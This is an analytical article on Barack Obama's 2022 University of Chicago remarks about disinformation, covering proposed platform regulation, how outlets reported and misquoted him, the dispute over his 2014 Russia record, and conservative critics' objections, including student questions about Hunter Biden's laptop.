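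Two recent bills go much further than Obama did. Representative Jim McGovern's Big Tech Accountability Act, which a campaign group welcomed in Malter (2026), *Rep. Jim McGovern Introduces Big Tech Accountability Act to Protect Americans’ Privacy*, would ban platforms from using personal data to target advertisements. According to Skeete's summary, *Big Tech Accountability Act*, it would also remove Section 230 immunity when platforms algorithmically target or profit from harmful content. Anyone who knowingly spread false information about elections, health or government services could face up to five years in prison. Obama said he didn't want this kind of policing, and it would be hard to defend in court because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that the First Amendment protects some deliberate lies.

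MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Social Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Murphy's In Real Life Act would instead use a tax. Platforms with at least $500 million in advertising revenue would be taxed at 10% to 50% if their automated systems promote content based on users' personal data. Obama wanted the companies to still be able to make money, while this bill would make personalised ranking less profitable.

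Some judges have started to narrow the immunity without waiting for Congress. In August 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a choking "challenge" after the app recommended a video of it. Citing Moody, the court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, while Section 230 covers only other people's. Another appeals court ruled for Facebook in a case about its algorithm in 2025, so the question is unsettled. Platforms that defend themselves against regulators by arguing that ranking is their own expression weaken their defense against lawsuits like the mother's.

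### Anonymity

Obama was vaguest about anonymity. He said it might need "modifications" but didn't specify any, and he wanted to preserve it for people in repressive societies. A remark in his Stanford speech may explain why he considered changes. He said that anonymity, together with the way posts look on a phone, can make it impossible to tell a peer-reviewed article by Anthony Fauci from a huckster's miracle cure.

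A platform could require real names, check identities privately while letting people post under pseudonyms, or only label automated accounts. Labels might help against the networks of fake sources that Applebaum described at the conference. But a real-name rule would have done little about the "death panels" and stolen-election claims, which Palin and Trump spread under their own names.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to privately verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from one company's services, and the next year the country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down. In the United States, a compulsory rule would conflict with Supreme Court decisions that protect anonymous political writing.

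An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that even bot-labelling laws, if carelessly written, could threaten anonymity and lead platforms to remove lawful posts by humans. For example, a person whom software mistakes for a bot may have to prove who they are. The essay recommends California's narrow labelling law as a possible model.

Obama's exception for repressive societies would also be difficult to apply, because someone would have to decide which countries qualify. People in free countries need anonymity too. Keller's examples include a gay teenager exploring online communities and a public figure who discusses infertility under a pseudonym. She was writing about researchers' access to data, so inspection could also weaken anonymity if Congress drafted the rules badly.

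The most defensible change might be to tell readers something about an account without naming its owner. In November 2025 X began showing the country or region where an account was based. Readers soon found popular accounts about American politics that appeared to operate from abroad, although some of the labels were wrong. Much of the legal pressure on anonymity comes from concern about children. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify visitors' ages.

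### New norms for online speech

Obama expected young people to help "reinvent" the earlier "rules, norms, practices, processes" for social media, and he thought this would take a while. He found some hope in the young people his foundation works with, who he said had learned to be sceptical of what they read online.

Obama was more concrete at Stanford, where he praised school districts that teach children to check a source. He also described a study in which researchers paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for almost a month. On some questions, the viewers' opinions moved five to ten points. Obama warned that this was only one study. It is also weak evidence for new norms, since the viewers changed their habits for money.

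Norms only work if people who break them are penalized, and a platform that ranks by engagement may instead give them a larger audience. The post-war standards that Obama admired depended on more than the good habits of audiences, because a few companies controlled most of the news and the law regulated broadcasters. At Stanford he mentioned the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to air contrasting views on public issues until regulators dropped it in 1987. A similar rule for social media would be very hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decision in Moody v. NetChoice.

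Regulation can support norms less directly. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the purpose of regulation should be to give social media companies incentives to become trustworthy institutions, with professional norms that serve the public. This makes more sense than leaving the job to young users, who have no control over how platforms rank content. It also raises fewer constitutional problems than telling companies what to show, though much depends on the incentives.

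In June 2025, Obama was still asking for new forms of journalism, better teaching so that children learn to tell facts from opinions, and "some government regulatory constraints around some of these business models". The quotation comes from MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative site that called the idea censorship.

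## How the conversation was reported and criticised

Obama asked for changes to advertising law, online anonymity and the secrecy around product design, but someone who read only one news report would probably have missed most of these proposals.

### What each outlet led with

Axios, CyberScoop and HuffPost led with Obama's admission that he had underestimated the danger, and The Atlantic put it in a headline the next day. He had said much the same in January 2017. OODA Loop's *Obama Says He Underestimated Threat Posed by Cyberattacks* (2017) takes its title from a Wall Street Journal headline that month. CyberScoop also overstated the 2022 admission by reporting that Obama "did not foresee" the threat. He told Goldberg that he had watched it unfold and had misjudged how vulnerable democracies were.

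The Chicago Sun-Times report stressed anger-based journalism and the profits that platforms make from conflict. Audacy put both in its headline, while Fox 32 Chicago ran the same text under a headline that mentioned only the journalism, which made it seem that Obama had come to criticise reporters. The Sun-Times also described his main demand loosely. It reported that he wanted companies to be more open about how they monitor content that leads to violence. Monitoring concerns only which posts a company removes, but the words the paper quoted were about "what their product designs are".

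People's World led with the profit motive and gave several paragraphs to a journalists' union and its fight with Alden Global Capital. The University of Chicago's own report began with Obama's warning against complacency.

CNN's Merica and O'Sullivan presented the evening as the public start of a new cause, and much of their article came from people around Obama. His adviser Eric Schultz called disinformation a "through line" connecting the pandemic, climate change and racial injustice. An unnamed adviser from the technology industry called Obama "naturally kind of a geek" and said Obama feared what the adviser called "political nihilism", in which people no longer know what to believe and give up on politics. Their comments help explain Obama's interest, but they come from allies.

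Merica and O'Sullivan also gave the fullest account of his proposals, covering algorithms, anonymity, Section 230 and the meat inspector comparison, though only in their last few paragraphs. People's World and the university reported none of them. Axios reported only one policy proposal, a coalition's call for President Biden to set up a task force. CyberScoop and HuffPost each gave one sentence to Obama's call for openness. The Sun-Times quoted that call at more length but left out Section 230 and anonymity.

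The Chicago Maroon covered the free-speech side of Obama's position but left out his demand for inspection. It quoted his line about not policing everything said online, but in the Sun-Times version the sentence continues with his complaint that the companies had not been forthcoming about their designs. The Maroon also listed the removal of Section 230 among the kinds of overregulation that worried him, but omitted his doubts about protecting microtargeted advertisements. Obama both defended free speech online and wanted tougher rules, but the Maroon emphasised the first position and CNN the second.

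### Quotations that changed

Obama said that Russia's invasion was a reminder to democracies that had become "flabby and confused and feckless", according to the Maroon. CyberScoop quoted him as saying "flabby and diffused and feckless". "Confused" is the more natural word, but the two sound alike, and only the Radio Atlantic recording can show which one he said.

Other differences change the meaning, and People's World is usually the outlier. HuffPost quotes Obama as saying that product design monetizes anger and "in some cases makes people very vulnerable". People's World quotes him as saying that design monetizes anger "because people are very vulnerable", which makes vulnerability a cause instead of an effect. Axios agrees with HuffPost, so the "because" is probably a mistake.

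The reports also disagree about what Obama thought could be "fatal". The university and the Maroon both report that he warned about a combination with ethno-nationalism, misogyny or racism. People's World reports that he said a combination with "a media ecosystem" could be fatal to democracy. The university's version also mentions democracy, but the Maroon follows the warning immediately with his remark about the risks for women, people of color and trans people, which makes the danger sound physical. He may well have meant both physical danger and danger to democracy.

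News outlets differ on how Obama defined disinformation. Axios and the Maroon reported that he described an effort to promote false information or suppress true information, while People's World reported "and" instead of "or". He can't have meant "and", because that would exclude someone who only spread lies. People's World also reported that his broken health care promise was about keeping doctors, while CNN quoted the promise about keeping plans.

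People's World is therefore a weak source for exact wording, but its quotation about "editorial choices" is easier to trust because Obama had used the same phrase with Goldberg in 2020.

### The dispute over Russia

Obama's answers about Russia drew some of the sharpest criticism, although they had little to do with social media. He said he was encouraged by how Europeans had responded to the 2022 invasion, whereas in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea and moved into eastern Ukraine, he "often had to drag them kicking and screaming" to respond. He said of Putin, "I don't know that the person I knew is the same" as the one leading the war. Obama said Putin had always been ruthless, but he would not necessarily have predicted five years earlier that Putin would "bet the farm in this way".

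Max Abrahms, who teaches international security at Northeastern University, called this "self-serving revisionist history" on Twitter, Fox News reported. A Wall Street Journal editorial made the same charge. Several local papers reprinted it, including the San Mateo Daily Journal, the Odessa American and the Sun-Gazette, which credited the Journal and ran it as *Obama runs from his record on Russia* (2022). The editorial argued that Obama had imposed only "mild, targeted sanctions" and had refused to sell Ukraine Javelin anti-tank missiles. It added that he had every reason to know what Putin was like, since his administration sought a "reset" with Russia in 2009, the year after Russia invaded Georgia.

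Rothman, in *Barack Obama Made the World a More Dangerous Place*, an article for the conservative magazine Commentary, found "little evidence" that Obama had put pressure on Europe. The record on sanctions is more favourable to Obama than his critics were. The United States and the European Union both began in March 2014 with measures against individuals. On 16 July, Washington restricted financing for several large Russian banks and energy companies. The EU took similar steps about two weeks later, after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down, killing 298 people, most of them Dutch. The United States therefore acted first in July, but the loss of the airliner may have influenced the Europeans more than Obama did.

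Joe Biden, then vice president, told a Harvard audience that October that Obama had almost had to embarrass Europe into accepting the economic cost of sanctions. Biden was hardly neutral, but his remark shows that Obama did not invent the story in 2022. The Journal's editorial also offers some support, since it concedes that Obama lobbied NATO allies to spend more on defense and that most ignored him. Even if the sanctions were mild, they could have gone further than reluctant allies wanted.

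Rothman also wrote that the administration never applied the Magnitsky Act, a 2012 law for punishing Russian officials who abuse human rights. This is wrong, because the US Treasury named 18 people under it in April 2013.

The critics have a much better case on weapons. Rothman wrote that Ukraine asked for anti-tank weapons and got "small boats, body armor, and binoculars". By 2015 the United States was also sending Humvees, small drones and radars for locating mortars, but Obama never agreed to send lethal arms. The Trump administration approved Javelin anti-tank missiles in 2017. Obama could have sent them without any European government's permission, so European reluctance does not explain his decision.

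According to Rothman, Obama's explanation in Chicago was that a "strongman who was aligned with Putin" had been in power in Ukraine and that parliament still had members tied to the old order. Rothman replied that the same parliament had removed the strongman, Viktor Yanukovych. It did so days before Russian troops took control of Crimea, so the explanation doesn't cover most of the period in which Ukraine was asking for weapons.

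Accounts differ on how much Obama conceded. According to Rothman, he insisted that he did all he could. Periskopi's *Barack Obama*, a translated account of the interview, reports that he accepted that much could have been done differently, but added that Americans had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. Fox News reported that James Clapper, his former director of national intelligence, said on CNN that week that the administration should have been tougher in 2014.

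Fox News also quoted Paul Niland, a businessman living in Ukraine, who pointed out that Russia had already invaded eight years earlier, while Obama was president. But Obama was talking about the size of the gamble, and trying to take Kyiv was a far bigger gamble than the 2014 operations.

What Obama said about Russia was selective but not false. He told Goldberg that normal democratic debate leaves "some play in the joints of how we interpret stuff", and his account of 2014 is a fair example of this. It would be hard to call it disinformation without applying the word to most politicians' accounts of their own records.

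### Criticism of the speaker and the setting

On the day of the Stanford speech, The New York Sun called Obama's campaign "the wrong message and the wrong messenger". To dispute the message, it cited research from MIT's Sloan School of Management that "very few people believe fake news". That is useful evidence against claims that such belief is widespread, but many people heard the stolen-election claim from a president, not a fake news site. The Sun's case against the messenger was weaker, because most of its examples concerned The New York Times, Twitter and Hillary Clinton's campaign rather than Obama.

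In *Obama & Co.'s Dishonest Disinformation Lecture*, published in The Federalist, Duffy (2022) compared the evening to "a fire prevention speech delivered by an arsonist". Her main evidence, in the extract on RealClearInvestigations, was that Obama's administration had "spied on the Donald Trump campaign" with a warrant based on the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports on Trump and Russia that Clinton's campaign had helped to fund. The FBI did rely on the dossier in 2016 to obtain a warrant to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump adviser, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found serious errors in the FBI's applications. But Page had left the campaign before the FBI obtained the warrant, and the extract offers no evidence that Obama was involved.

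Duffy was also a co-founder and the managing editor of the Chicago Thinker, a conservative and libertarian student newspaper, according to *Brave Chicago Thinker Gives Media Regime a Bad Case of ‘the Vapors’* (Kass, 2022). The Thinker ran the same article as The Federalist, which Power Line (2022) quoted at length, so the students and The Federalist were not independent critics.

The Chicago Thinker's *Barack Obama and Company Dishonestly Lecture UChicago Students on ‘Disinformation’*, excerpted on the site Wirepoints, raised a better objection. Obama had said that "you have to fight to provide people the information they need" to govern themselves, and the article asked who gets to decide which information is good. In CyberScoop's report, the remark follows a passage about press freedom and the rule of law, so he was probably not proposing that anyone should choose what information the public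 gets. The question is still worth asking about any law against falsehood, and Geoffrey Stone raised it at the conference.

The Spectator attacked the whole guest list. It complained that Goldberg had never followed up his 2020 report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump had called dead American soldiers "suckers" and "losers". John Kelly, Trump's former chief of staff, confirmed those remarks on the record in October 2023, though Trump denies them.

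The Spectator then accused Obama of two disinformation campaigns: the health care promise and his administration's early suggestion that an anti-Islam video had led to the 2012 attack in Benghazi, Libya. The CIA's first talking points had also described a spontaneous demonstration, so the Benghazi charge depends on what Obama knew at the time. The Spectator added that nobody from The Atlantic had seen the irony of inviting him, but Goldberg and Obama had discussed the health care promise on stage.

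### The students' questions

Two other exchanges from the conference, neither involving Obama, spread widely online, and several critics wrote about them alongside his remarks. Both questioners were first-year students who wrote for the Chicago Thinker, and both asked about Hunter Biden's laptop.

In October 2020, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of Democratic presidential candidate Joe Biden. Twitter blocked links to the story, and a group of former intelligence officials suggested that Russia might be behind it. In March 2022, a few weeks before the conference, The New York Times reported that it had authenticated some of the emails.

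On 6 April, Daniel Schmidt asked Anne Applebaum whether the media had been wrong to immediately dismiss the laptop as Russian disinformation. She replied that Hunter Biden's business relationships had nothing to do with who should be president and that she did not find the story "interesting". According to Kass, Schmidt had introduced his question with a line from a 2020 article of hers, which said that people outside the "Fox News bubble" did not need to learn about Hunter Biden. Her answer was consistent with that article but did not address Schmidt's question of whether journalists had labelled true information as false. The question was reasonable at a conference on disinformation, especially as Obama's definition also covers suppression.

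Christopher Phillips questioned the CNN host Brian Stelter the next day. He listed several stories that he said CNN had got wrong, including the laptop, and asked whether it was a coincidence that the mistakes "magically all go in one direction". Stelter joked that it was time for lunch, then called the criticism "a popular right-wing narrative". He said that news outlets should admit their mistakes and mentioned that he and a Biden aide had yelled at each other the last time they spoke, but he did not discuss any of the stories. *The Atlantic boss claims 'disinfo' conference subjected to 'disinformation campaigns'*, a Fox News article (Wulfsohn, 2022), reports that Phillips later thanked Stelter for continuing the conversation after the panel.

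Kass complained that Chicago's media had covered Obama's warnings and ignored the students. The Chicago Maroon did report the exchange with Stelter, but it described the question only as one about left-leaning bias and left out Phillips's examples.

On the last day, Goldberg told the audience that the conference had "been the subject of disinformation campaigns on social media", which he called a darkly humorous measure of the conference's success. He did not name anyone, but the Thinker took the remark as an attack on its reporting. Mediaite's headline, *Atlantic Editor-in-Chief at ‘Disinformation’ Conference Says Student Reporters Waging ‘Disinformation Campaigns’*, presented that reading as fact, although the article said only that Goldberg "appeared to refer" to the students. If he did mean them, he misused the word "disinformation". The Thinker's captions were partisan, and one said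 that Phillips had "absolutely smoke[d]" CNN, but the clips showed real questions and the answers that Applebaum and Stelter gave.
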